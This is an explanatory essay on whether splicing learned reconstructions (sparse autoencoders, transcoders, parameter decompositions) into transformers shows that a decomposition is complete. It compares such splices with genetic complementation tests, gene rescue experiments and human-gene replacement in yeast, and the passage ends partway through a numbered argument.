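# Functional replacement tests as evidence that a neural network decomposition is complete

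## Replacing part of a network with a learned reconstruction

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study how trained neural networks compute their outputs, often by decomposing a network, or one of its layers, into simpler learned parts that they hope to understand one at a time. They often check a decomposition with a functional replacement test, in which they use the learned parts to reconstruct an internal signal or component, put the reconstruction into the network in place of the original, and measure how well the network still works. Whether a small drop in performance shows that the decomposition is complete depends on what the researchers replaced and which of two meanings of "complete" they use.

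### Transformers and their loss

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. That vector starts the residual stream, a running total that each token position carries through the network. A layer does not overwrite the total. It computes something from the total and adds the result. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the update at layer $\ell$ as

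$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. (The equations leave out some rescaling steps.)

The attention part moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds the weighted mixture of their information to the stream. The MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The outputs of that function are the activations of the layer's neurons. Because every layer only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the starting vector plus all the attention and MLP outputs so far. This makes splicing easy, since a researcher can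 replace one term in the sum without modifying the other components.

At the end, the network converts the residual stream at each position into a probability for every token that might come next. Cross-entropy loss scores those probabilities against the real text. For each position it takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that in fact came next, and then averages over positions:

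$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(\text{token}_{i+1} \mid \text{tokens up to } i).$$

Loss is measured in nats. A network that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) studied a small four-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens. Guessing uniformly over that vocabulary would give a loss of about 10.8 nats per token, and the trained network had a loss of 2.71.

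### Four kinds of decomposition

The obvious parts to study would be the neurons, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the overlap. It takes an activation vector $x$ from one place in the network and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the standard form as an encoder and a decoder:

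$$z = f(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}}z + b^{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $f$ is typically a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, so $z$ is a long list made up mostly of zeros. The decoder multiplies each nonzero entry by its own direction (a column of $W^{\text{dec}}$) and adds up the results. If only entries 17 and 904 are active, at strengths 2 and 0.5, the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is twice direction 17 plus half of direction 904, plus a constant. Training minimises

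$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1\right].$$

The first term penalises the distance between the signal and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the absolute values in $z$, weighted by $\lambda$. Counting the nonzero entries would measure sparsity more directly, but as Barez and colleagues explain, the derivative of that count is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries. The dictionaries are large. For Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 directions, 32 times the number of dimensions in the activation, with an average of 80 to 320 active at once.

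A per-layer transcoder uses the same two equations, but its target is an MLP's output, which it has to produce from that MLP's input. The first term of the loss in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) is therefore $\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2$, where TC is the transcoder. The change looks small, and Olah (2025) says in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that he underrated it at the time. Whereas an SAE describes what a vector contains, a transcoder is a hypothesis about how a layer computes one vector from another, so it can be wrong in ways that a choice of directions cannot.

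The cross-layer transcoder goes further. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained one in which each learned part (a "feature") reads the residual stream at a single layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

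Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the reconstruction of the MLP output there, and JumpReLU is a ReLU with a learned threshold. If several layers in a row do little except strengthen the same "Copenhagen" signal, one cross-layer feature can replace the whole chain, which gives a shorter explanation. But as Ameisen and colleagues point out, the chain may have been part of how the original network worked, and the decomposition no longer contains it.

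Parameter decomposition leaves activations alone and splits up the weights, the learned numbers in the network's matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices plus a remainder,

$$W^l = \sum_c \vec{U}_c^{\,l}(\vec{V}_c^{\,l})^{\top} + \Delta^l,$$

in which every $\vec{U}\vec{V}^\top$ is a rank-one matrix, one that detects a single direction in its input and writes a single direction to its output. They also train a second network to estimate which of these pieces matter for a given input. The pieces and the remainder add up to the original weights by construction, so putting all of them back proves nothing. The test only starts when the researcher leaves some out.

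| Decomposition | What it reads | What it outputs | What a splice removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | An activation vector | An approximation of the same vector | The signal, though not the layers that computed it |
| Per-layer transcoder | The input to one MLP | An approximation of that MLP's output | The MLP |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream at each layer | Approximate MLP outputs at that layer and later ones | Usually every MLP |
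| Parameter decomposition | The weight matrices | Simpler matrices that sum to them | The weights judged unimportant for the input |

### One splice, step by step

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ran the same splice on nine language models. One was Gemma-2-9B, a nine-billion-parameter relative of the model above.

1. Run the host network on a passage of text as far as the output of its middle layer, and take the residual-stream vector $x$ at each position.
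2. Pass $x$ through the SAE, which in this case may use no more than 64 of its directions at a time, to get $\hat{x}$. The difference $x - \hat{x}$ is the error term.
3. Put $\hat{x}$ where $x$ was and throw the error term away.
4. Let the remaining layers run on $\hat{x}$ with their weights unchanged.
5. Compare the resulting predictions with those of the intact network on the same text.

The intact network had a loss of 2.884 nats over about 18,000 predictions. The splice raised the loss to 2.965, an increase of 0.080 that Delisle and Tan call the splice cost. The geometric mean probability of the correct token fell from about 5.6 to 5.2 per cent. This was the smallest splice cost among the nine models, and the largest was 0.238 nats, for Pythia-6.9B.

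The comparison in the last step can use measures other than the difference in loss. Researchers also count how often the two networks agree on the most probable next token, or compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities the networks assign to all possible next tokens and is zero only when those probabilities are identical. The choice matters because agreement and KL divergence compare the networks with each other, while cross-entropy loss compares each network with the text. Loss recovered, a popular score, is also based on cross-entropy and rescales the change in loss relative to the increase caused by deleting the signal.

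For a transcoder, the procedure changes at the second and third steps. Dunefsky and colleagues remove the MLP and have the transcoder compute the layer's output from the layer's input. This is more demanding than an SAE splice, in which every original layer up to the chosen point still runs and the SAE only has to reconstruct the result without losing anything the later layers need. A good score in an SAE splice is evidence about how well the SAE describes the signal, but not about how the network produced it.

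Splicing $\hat{x}$ into the network is more informative than measuring how close it is to $x$, because distance is a poor guide to function. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, nearly all the variance in the middle-layer activations lies along one direction that is easy to reproduce. An ordinary SAE therefore explained 99.96 per cent of the variance but still missed a third of the variance in all the other directions. When Delisle and Tan handled the dominant direction separately, explained variance rose only to 99.98 per cent, but the degradation caused by the splice fell from 0.115 to 0.065 nats.

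The two measures can rank methods in opposite orders. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in each MLP of Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear correction on what was left. The pruned MLPs were much further from the true MLP output than transcoders were, but splicing them into the network gave a lower KL divergence from the original network. Evidently, some of what the transcoders reproduced accurately made little difference to the network's predictions.

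### One layer or all of them

In the Gemma example, a single reconstruction sits inside an otherwise original network, and later layers may compensate for small errors. Replacing a whole class of components at once produces a replacement model, whose output depends much more on the decomposition. Every reconstruction after the first receives inputs that earlier reconstructions have altered, so those inputs differ from the ones it was trained on.

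The largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues built for an 18-layer language model had 10 million features and an average reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent per layer. When it replaced every MLP and attention was left in place, the model's top next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. The prompts were harder than average, because the researchers kept only those that the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence. Even so, the errors add up across layers, which a single-layer test would not show.

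How much a replacement appears to degrade the network depends on the inputs and on what counts as the same output. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement model for a 0.6-billion-parameter network predicted the same top token as the original 98.7 per cent of the time, on a small set of prompts from the memory tasks under study. The higher agreement than in the previous experiment can't be attributed entirely to the choice of prompts, because the networks and transcoders also differ, but it may not hold for general text. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports a test in which transcoders replaced all 32 MLPs of the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. Over 512 prompts, the images kept their composition and style and differed mostly in textures, small objects and sharp edges. Whether the replacement passes the test depends on whether the decomposition was supposed to explain fine detail.

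Parameter decomposition can cover attention as well as MLPs. Bushnaq and colleagues split all 24 weight matrices in the layers of their small transformer. The network's loss was 2.72 with every learned piece but without the remainder, compared with 2.71 for the original. The loss was 2.94 with only the pieces marked as having any importance for the given input, about 205 per token position out of roughly 10,000 in use overall. This second loss tests the explanation, since the claim of interest is that a few pieces at a time are enough.

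When Ameisen and colleagues study a particular prompt, they make the replacement model's outputs match the original model's exactly by adding the error terms back in and holding the attention patterns fixed at their original values. This match does not count as a successful replacement test, because a bad decomposition would match exactly too, with larger error terms.

### Two meanings of "complete"

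Suppose a splice goes well, with no error terms added back. One thing this could mean is that the decomposition has output completeness: on the inputs considered, it reproduces everything the network does. The other is mechanistic faithfulness: the decomposition reaches its outputs by the same internal steps as the original. ("Completeness score" also has a narrower technical use. In Ameisen and colleagues, and in later work such as *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), it rates a diagram of the computation behind one prediction by how much of that computation runs through learned features and how much through error terms.)

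Olah uses sorting algorithms to show that a program can have one of the two properties without the other. Given the list 3, 1, 4, 2, selection sort finds the smallest number and swaps it to the front, then does the same with the remaining numbers, so the list becomes 1, 3, 4, 2, then 1, 2, 4, 3, and finally 1, 2, 3, 4. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half to get 1, 3 and 2, 4, and then merges the halves. Both programs return the same answer for any list of numbers, so someone who replaced one with the other inside a larger program and checked only the answers would find nothing wrong.

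Yet a description of selection sort is a false account of a computer running merge sort. If the last step of each program is skipped, selection sort returns 1, 2, 4, 3, while merge sort returns 1, 3, 2, 4. Merge sort is also far faster on long lists. Someone with the wrong description will predict every ordinary output correctly, but will be wrong about how the program scales and what it does when damaged or edited. People who want to repair or modify a neural network, or predict its behavior on unfamiliar inputs, face much the same problem.

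A splice compares outputs, so it directly supports only output completeness, for the inputs tested and at the precision of the measurement. Bushnaq and colleagues call good reconstruction necessary but not sufficient for a faithful decomposition. If the spliced network fails, the decomposition has missed a mechanism or included a spurious one, but a network can also succeed for reasons other than the decomposition having found the right mechanism.

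A successful replacement is still some evidence, and its strength depends on where the match has to hold. Olah observes that two sorting programs forced to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably have to be the same program. Layer-by-layer transcoders face a similar constraint because each one has to reproduce its own layer's output, which confines any wrong mechanism to a single layer. Olah shows with a toy network that a wrong mechanism can still occur there. Training for the final output alone removes the constraint. With SAEs trained that way, even the untouched layers of the host network may behave unusually. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) raises the worry that the spliced network may reach the right output through "an importantly different pathway", and tests an extra training term that keeps the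 later layers close to their original activations.

A splice succeeds when the network's outputs survive the replacement. We still have to determine which of the two kinds of completeness this supports, how strongly, and how much we can learn from it about the steps that produced the outputs.

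## Complementation tests and rescue experiments in genetics

Geneticists used restored function as evidence long before anyone inserted a reconstruction into a neural network. They start with an organism that has a defect, supply a possible substitute, and see whether the normal trait returns. "Complementation" covers three experiments of this kind, which support different conclusions.

A gene is a stretch of DNA that typically specifies one protein. Plants and animals usually carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent. A mutation changes the DNA of a copy, and geneticists call the different versions of a gene alleles. A mutation is recessive if an organism with one mutant copy and one normal copy looks normal, and dominant if that organism shows the mutant trait. Mutations that destroy a protein are often recessive, because the normal copy makes enough of it.

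In a complementation test, a geneticist crosses two mutants that share an abnormal trait and examines the offspring to find out whether the two mutations damage the same gene. In a rescue experiment, the researcher adds a piece of DNA to just one mutant. Cross-species replacement is a rescue experiment in which the researcher removes or switches off the host's own gene and puts in the matching gene from another species.

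| Experiment | What is broken | What the researcher supplies | What the researcher measures | What a normal result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complementation test | The same trait in two mutant strains | A second set of chromosomes, through a cross | The trait in the offspring | The two mutations damage different genes |
| Rescue experiment | One gene, known or suspected, in one strain | A working copy of a gene | The trait in the treated mutant | The added gene can supply what the mutant lacks |
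| Cross-species replacement | The host's own version of a gene | The matching gene from another species | Usually survival or growth | The foreign gene can do what this host needs from its own |

### Crossing two white-flowered plants

Suppose a plant makes purple pigment in two steps. Enzyme A converts one colourless substance into another, and enzyme B converts the second into the pigment. The working alleles of the enzymes' genes are $A$ and $B$, and the broken ones are $a$ and $b$. A plant with two broken copies of either gene has white flowers, so a geneticist who finds two white strains can't tell by looking whether the same gene is broken in both.

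Say the first strain lacks enzyme A and the second lacks enzyme B. Every offspring gets $a$ and $B$ from one parent and $A$ and $b$ from the other:

$$aaBB \times AAbb \;\rightarrow\; AaBb \quad \text{(purple)}.$$

Each offspring has one working copy of each gene, so both steps run and the flowers are purple. The mutations complement each other, so the geneticist concludes that they are in different genes.

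Now say both strains have a fault in gene A, possibly at different places along it, which we can write as $a_1$ and $a_2$:

$$a_1a_1BB \times a_2a_2BB \;\rightarrow\; a_1a_2BB \quad \text{(white)}.$$

These offspring have no working copy of A, so the pathway stops at the first step and the flowers stay white. Because the mutations fail to complement, the geneticist assigns them to the same gene.

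The test requires no knowledge of the enzymes or the DNA sequence, so it became a standard way to sort large collections of mutants. Yook (2005), in *Complementation*, a handbook chapter on the nematode worm *C. elegans*, gives the example of Sydney Brenner, who sorted 256 mutations into 77 groups, each representing one gene. Crossing every possible pair would have taken 32,640 crosses, but geneticists usually map mutations to a region of a chromosome first and then need to cross only those that lie close together.

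The purple offspring show that the two mutations lie in different genes, but not that A and B are the only genes the pigment needs. If both strains carried working copies of a third gene, C, it would contribute to the purple colour unnoticed. The only way to find C is to collect more white mutants until one turns up with C broken. So even an ideal cross can't establish that a list of genes is complete.

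### What the cross takes for granted

The test doesn't work if one of the mutations is dominant, because the offspring would be white even if the other mutation were in a different gene, and the geneticist would wrongly assign both to the same gene. To rule this out, geneticists usually cross each mutant with a normal plant and check that the offspring are purple. Yook makes an exception for some semi-dominant mutations, which geneticists can still assign to genes if an organism with one mutant copy looks clearly different from an organism with two.

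The geneticist also has to decide which trait counts. The worm gene *lin-3* takes part in several processes, including vulval development, the development of the male's mating structures, and fertility. The mutation *e1417* disrupts only the vulva, while *n1058* affects the vulva weakly and has strong effects elsewhere. Although both mutations are in *lin-3*, the two strains look as if they have different genes broken, and the mutations complement each other for vulval development.

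Finally, everything else that the trait depends on must work. Suppose the first white strain has an unnoticed second fault, so that it is $aabb$ instead of $aaBB$. Crossing it with $AAbb$ gives $Aabb$, which is white, and the geneticist will wrongly put the mutations in genes A and B in the same group. A single mutation that damages two genes can cause the same confusion. In *C. elegans*, the neighbouring genes *cha-1* and *unc-17* share some of the DNA that controls them. Most mutations in *unc-17* complement mutations in *cha-1*, but Yook describes three that don't. One of these deletes DNA between the two genes, which *unc-17* needs and *cha-1* most likely needs too.

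### Different genes that fail to complement

The offspring of a cross between mutants in different genes can look mutant even when both mutations are recessive and the host is otherwise healthy. Yook gives two models of how this happens, both based on the offspring having only one good copy of each gene.

In the dosage model, the mutations reduce the amounts of two products that serve the same process. The organism can tolerate a shortage of either product but not of both.

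In the poison model, a faulty protein spoils the larger structure that it joins. Suppose a structure consists of one A protein and one B protein, and doesn't work if either is faulty. In an $AaBB$ plant, half of the A proteins are faulty, so half of the structures work. The same goes for $AABb$. In $AaBb$, a structure needs a good A and a good B, and if they pair at random the working share is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{2}=\tfrac{1}{4}.$$

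If the plant needs a third of its structures to work, both mutations are recessive by the usual check, but the offspring of the cross are abnormal. Geneticists have found real cases in fruit flies and yeast, involving the two kinds of tubulin that join to form the cell's internal scaffolding, and in *C. elegans*, involving several of the collagens that make up the worm's outer skin.

One way to catch the error is to produce a second kind of offspring, with both mutations on the same chromosome and a normal partner chromosome. If the mutations are in one gene, this organism has one intact copy of the gene and should look normal, unlike the offspring of the original cross. If they are in two genes, it has one good and one bad copy of each, as before, and should look just as abnormal. This rule also has exceptions, but the comparison distinguishes the two possibilities in most cases.

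When mutations in different genes fail to complement, they can be mistaken for mutations in the same gene, but the failure is still informative. It often means that the two genes' proteins physically touch, so some geneticists look for such failures to find a protein's partners. Yook notes that these failures are rare in ordinary complementation tests, since the mutations tested usually come from the same small region of a chromosome.

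### Two faults in one gene that make up for each other

The opposite error matters more for arguments from restored function. In this case, both mutations are in the same gene and the offspring have no intact copy of it, yet the trait is normal. Geneticists call this intragenic complementation, and Yook describes several ways it can happen.

In *C. elegans*, complementation between two mutations in the same gene is most often reported for genes with more than one function. Worms need *gld-1*, for example, to make both sperm and eggs. One class of mutation leaves the worm with only sperm, and another leaves it with only eggs. A worm with one copy of each mutation makes both sperm and eggs, because each faulty protein still does the job that the other can't.

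Two mutations in the same gene can also complement each other when one of them produces a harmful protein. In the collagen gene *sqt-1*, the mutation *sc101* produces a protein that interferes with skin assembly, while *sc103* produces no protein. Worms with one copy of each look normal even though nothing replaces the missing working protein, apparently because they make less of the harmful protein than worms with two copies of *sc101*.

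Sometimes the pattern of results shows that two mutations can fail to complement each other without being in the same gene, or complement each other despite being in the same gene. If failure to complement always meant "same gene" and complementation always meant "different genes", two mutations that both fail to complement a third would also fail to complement each other. Mutations in *eat-2*, which specifies part of a channel that the worm needs for swallowing food, fall into five classes. Class A mutations fail to complement those in every other class, which under this rule would put all the mutations in one gene. But mutations in the other four classes can complement each other, so no assignment of mutations to genes under the rule fits the results.

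The third route involves proteins that work in groups. Many enzymes consist of several copies of the same chain, so an organism with two different alleles for that chain builds enzymes that contain both versions. Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel proposed in 1964 that two differently damaged chains might form a working enzyme together. For decades geneticists knew of scattered examples and assumed the effect was rare.

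Tang, Cromie and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting epistasis across proteins by structural logic*, tested the idea systematically on argininosuccinate lyase (ASL), a human enzyme that helps the body get rid of ammonia. Too little ASL activity causes a serious metabolic disease. Yeast has its own version, which it needs to make the amino acid arginine. The researchers deleted the yeast gene, inserted variants of the human one, and measured how well the cells grew without arginine. Yeast can live with one set of chromosomes or two, so the researchers could first measure each variant alone and then mate two strains to get a cell with both.

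In an earlier poster, *ASL deficiency* (Tang, Cromie and colleagues, 2024), the team started with roughly 2,400 variants that each changed one amino acid, selected variants that were inactive on their own, and tested about 5,400 pairs of them. About 3,600 of these pairs involved variants in the enzyme's active sites, the pockets where the chemical reaction happens. Yeast carrying about 2,200 of those 3,600 pairs grew nearly as well as normal yeast.

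PNRI's *Two Wrongs Make a Right* (2026), a statement from the institute where the team works, says that over 60 per cent of pairs of individually damaging variants could restore healthy activity. The magazine The Scientist reported that the same share recovered to 80 to 100 per cent of normal. On the poster's counts, however, 60 per cent is the share among active-site pairs, and the same 2,200 successes are about 41 per cent of all 5,400 pairs. Both figures are far too high for recovery to be a rare exception, but they do not describe mutations in general, because the team chose pairs of inactive variants in a single enzyme.

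The enzyme's structure explains this. ASL consists of four identical chains with four active sites. Each site sits where chains meet, so different regions of different chains form its walls. Suppose one variant has a fault in region 1 and another has a fault in region 2. In a cell with only the first variant, every site has a faulty region 1. In a cell with both, some sites happen to get region 1 from a chain whose fault is in region 2, and region 2 from a chain whose fault is in region 1, so they contain no fault. The faults end up in the other sites. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with two arrangements of the same four chains, one with two intact sites and one with none.

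If the cell makes equal amounts of the two chains and they mix at random, a site has a one-in-two chance of getting a good region 1 and the same chance of getting a good region 2, so on average a quarter of the sites are intact. The same calculation in the poison model also gave a quarter, which was too little there but seems to be nearly enough for yeast that has to make arginine. This experiment measures activity by growth, which can be close to normal while most of the enzyme's active sites are still broken.

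Whether two mutations complement each other depends on their positions and hardly at all on which amino acids are substituted. At position 160, in the centre of the active site, the researchers tried six different substitutions, and all six complemented the same set of partners. This regularity makes complementation predictable. Tang and colleagues trained a machine-learning model that predicted it in ASL with 99.6 per cent accuracy. The same model was over 90 per cent accurate on fumarase, an enzyme with a similar shape but a very different sequence. They estimate that the approach could extend to at least 4 per cent of human proteins.

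A second enzyme, ASS, which carries out the step before ASL, gave a cleaner test because the researchers used its structure to predict the effect before anyone had seen it. In *Functional profiling of 2,193 ASS1 missense variants*, Lo, Cromie and colleagues (2026) noticed that a loop from one chain lies next to the active site of its neighbour, and guessed that the two form a shared site. If so, an inactive loop variant should complement an inactive pocket variant, but two variants from the same region should not. They mated strains carrying three loop variants and seven pocket variants. Pairs from different regions consistently recovered substantial activity, while pairs from the same region stayed inactive.

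A normal result in a complementation test does not strictly imply that the cell has an intact copy of any mutated gene. The usual conclusion, that the mutations are in different genes, is probably right when the gene's protein works alone and has one function. For a protein built from several identical chains, a geneticist needs to know the structure before drawing that conclusion.

### Controls in a rescue experiment

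A rescue experiment avoids some of these problems because the researcher chooses which gene to add. The gene usually goes into the cell on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that the cell copies along with its own. If the mutant recovers, the added gene is the obvious explanation, and researchers use controls to rule out others.

The first control is an empty plasmid, which lacks the gene. Getting DNA into cells involves stress, drug selection, and a change of growth medium, any of which could affect the trait. Some mutants also recover by themselves. The researcher therefore treats a second batch of the mutant the same way, but with the empty plasmid.

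*Atypical Presentation of IARS1-Related Disorder* contains a neat version of this control. *IARS1* is a human gene for an enzyme that cells need to build proteins. Yeast can't live without its own version, so the researchers could not simply delete it and then add the human gene to the dead cells. Their solution took several steps:

1. They used yeast whose own gene was gone from its chromosomes, and which stayed alive thanks to a spare copy on a maintenance plasmid.
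2. They added a second plasmid carrying the normal human gene, a patient's variant of it, or nothing.
3. They grew the cells on a chemical that only lets cells survive if they have lost the maintenance plasmid. From then on the cells depended on the second plasmid.

The cells with the empty plasmid did not grow, which shows that the yeast gene was necessary and that no leftover activity was keeping the cells alive. Without that result, growth with the human gene would have been little evidence that it could replace the yeast gene.

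A cell with a full plasmid has extra DNA to copy and a foreign protein to make, so it differs from a cell with an empty plasmid in more than the protein's function. A plasmid carrying a disabled copy of the gene is a closer match. *Recessive, pathogenic AARS1 variants display variable loss-of-function and dominant-negative effects* describes a test of 16 disease variants of a related human gene in yeast, alongside a normal copy and a copy with a mutation already known to abolish its function. Yeast with the disabled copy did not grow. Yeast with the normal human copy grew, but less than yeast with the yeast gene on the same plasmid. The comparison with the yeast gene shows how much growth the method allows when the right gene is in place.

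A study of a third gene from the same family, *Asparaginyl-tRNA synthetase (NARS1) variants implicated in dominant neurological phenotypes display dominant-negative properties*, kept the strains even more alike. Every strain received the same empty plasmid and a second plasmid carrying a normal, disabled or patient version of the gene. Any difference in growth between two strains must therefore come from the version of the gene.

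Researchers must also control how much of the protein the cell makes. Many rescue plasmids exist in dozens of copies per cell and carry a strong promoter, a DNA sequence that increases the gene's expression. A badly weakened enzyme might pass the test because there is so much of it, and large amounts of an unrelated protein can sometimes compensate for a missing one. Some foreign proteins are also toxic in large amounts, which can hide a real rescue.

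Lo and colleagues addressed this in their work on ASS. They replaced the yeast gene on the chromosome with a single copy of the human gene, controlled by the yeast gene's own switch. Yeast with neither gene didn't grow without arginine, but yeast with the human gene grew 73 per cent as well as normal yeast.

The missing 27 per cent looks like a sign that the human enzyme is a slightly poor substitute. But DNA has several ways to spell most amino acids, and yeast and humans favour different spellings. When the researchers respelled the human gene to suit yeast, without changing the protein, growth rose to 98 per cent. Most of the shortfall therefore came from how the gene was written and not from what the protein could do. (What an incomplete rescue means in general is a harder matter, because the amount of protein is only one of the possible causes.)

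With the respelled gene, two harmless variants grew at 98 and 97 per cent of normal, and two disease variants grew at 0 and 1 per cent, so the test distinguished the two groups correctly. Lo and colleagues then tested 56 variants listed in clinical databases as causing or probably causing disease, and 22 of them grew at 85 per cent of normal or better.

The test detected 20 of the 23 disease variants in the active site and 10 of the 20 that affect the protein's folding or stability, but only 2 of the 11 at the surface where two chains join. That surface may matter more in human cells than in yeast, or these variants may do only mild damage, which yeast can tolerate. Lo and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right. They conclude that poor growth is evidence that a variant is harmful, but that good growth should not count as evidence that it is harmless.

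This asymmetry holds even though the experiment was fully controlled. The controls show that the added gene caused the recovery, but they can't make growth sensitive to every property of the protein. A property that the host doesn't need will not affect the result.

Measuring growth in more detail helps a little. *Evolution-guided yeast complementation reveals functional differences in human PSPH variants* describes a test that tracks growth over time and under different conditions. A simpler test that only checks whether cells have grown by the end would miss a slow strain that eventually catches up.

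### Human genes in yeast

The experiments with ASL and ASS depend on the fact that human genes often work in yeast. This is surprising, because the two species last had a common ancestor about a billion years ago. According to the review *Humanized yeast to model human biology, disease and evolution*, they still share more than 2,000 genes, about 30 per cent of the yeast genome.

Sharing a gene in this sense means that the two versions descend from the same ancestral gene, but one may not be able to do the other's job. In 2015, researchers reported a large-scale test of whether it can. They considered 547 genes that yeast can't grow without and that have exactly one counterpart in humans, so that no similar gene could compensate for the missing one. They selected 469 of these.

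The researchers used three methods to remove the yeast gene: a switch that turns the gene off when they add a drug, a fragile version of the gene that stops working when the yeast gets warm, and outright deletion. They first checked that losing the gene badly harmed growth, then tested whether the human gene could restore growth. Seventy-three of the human genes were toxic to yeast at the expression level first used, but the researchers could test 66 of these after lowering it.

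The experiments gave clear results for 414 genes. In 176 cases, or 43 per cent, the human gene could replace the yeast gene in at least one of the three kinds of strain. Adding cases from earlier publications brought the share to 47 per cent. The true share could be somewhat lower, because success in only one kind of strain is a lenient standard, or somewhat higher, because some human genes may have failed due to the amount of protein or another technical reason.

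Pairs of genes whose proteins had more than half of their amino acids in common were usually interchangeable, and pairs with less than a fifth in common usually weren't. Most pairs lie in between, where similarity was a poor guide to whether one gene could replace the other.

The best predictor of success was the pathway or structure in which a gene's protein works. Genes in the same group tended to be either all replaceable or all non-replaceable. In the pathway that makes sterols (cholesterol in humans, a close relative in yeast), 17 of 19 human genes worked. None of the 13 genes tested from a protein-folding machine and two structures that start the copying of DNA did. Shorter genes and more active ones also did better. A statistical model combining such features ranked a replaceable gene above a non-replaceable one about 83 per cent of the time.

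A plausible reason is that an enzyme in a metabolic pathway mainly has to handle the right small molecule, which is the same in both species, while a part of a larger machine has to fit neighbours that have changed. Replacement therefore tests a protein's fit with the host as well as its own abilities. A successful replacement gives some information about that fit. Lo and colleagues point out that because human ASS works in yeast, it doesn't depend on any partner found only in humans.

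A gene from one species can rescue a mutant of another even if the gene has a different role in each. *A live bacteria enzyme assay for identification of human disease mutations* reports that human ASL can replace the corresponding gene in the bacterium *E. coli*. Humans use ASL in the cycle that disposes of ammonia. *E. coli* has no such cycle and uses the enzyme to make arginine. The chemical reaction is the same in both species, and the rescue is good evidence of that, but inferring the enzyme's purpose in humans from its purpose in the bacterium would lead to the wrong conclusion.

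The proteasome, which breaks down unwanted proteins in cells, shows that a replacement test sometimes supports only a narrow conclusion. The 2015 team tested 28 human proteasome parts in yeast, and 21 worked. The seven that failed formed two clusters of neighboring parts, and five of the seven belonged to a single ring at the proteasome's core. One of those five, β2, normally cuts other proteins. The team searched for altered versions of human β2 that would work in yeast and found that changing one amino acid was enough.

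They then disabled the cutting site in this improved version, and the yeast still grew. Yeast can do without the cutting activity of β2 as long as the rest of the machine assembles around it, so the cells had been missing a part of the right shape.

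## What carries over from a gene rescue to a network splice

In both a gene rescue and a network splice, a researcher disables one part of a working system, supplies a substitute, and checks whether normal behaviour returns. The controls used in genetics also have counterparts in network splicing, although none is an exact equivalent.

| Rescue experiment | Network splice | Where the two differ |
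|---|---|---|
| Mutation | Ablation | A mutant gene may keep some activity; an ablation removes the component's whole contribution |
| Added gene | Reconstruction | Researchers train the reconstruction to match what it replaces |
| Organism | Host network | An organism can adjust the activity of its other genes; the host's weights stay fixed |
| Trait, such as growth | Loss | Growth is one trait; the loss averages over every kind of prediction |
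| Empty plasmid, or "empty vector" | Ablation baseline | The ablated network serves as both the mutant and the control |
| Disabled copy of the gene | Dictionary with random parts | A disabled enzyme does nothing; random directions can still carry part of a signal |

A splice has much less in common with a complementation test than with a gene rescue. Researchers use a complementation test to find out whether two mutants have the same broken gene. In a splice, the researcher already knows which component is missing, and there is no second damaged network to supply an intact copy of it.

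The closest biological analogue to a network splice is cross-species replacement. A human gene put into yeast differs in sequence from the yeast gene it replaces, much as a transcoder's weights differ from those of the MLP it replaces. If the yeast grows, biologists conclude that the human gene can do what the yeast needs from its own gene. They don't conclude that the two proteins work identically, let alone that they have a full account of how yeast makes arginine. Calling a decomposition complete because the spliced network performs well is a much stronger conclusion from the same kind of result.

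### From a good score to a complete decomposition

Written out in full, the argument for that stronger conclusion is:

1. Removing the component and putting nothing in its place makes the network much worse.
2. With the reconstruction in its place, the network works almost as well as the original.
3. The original component does none of its old work during the splice.
4. So the reconstruction does the component's work, at least on the inputs tested.
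5. If a reconstruction made of sparse, simple parts does a component's work, it does so in the same way as the component.
6. So the decomposition captures the component's computation.

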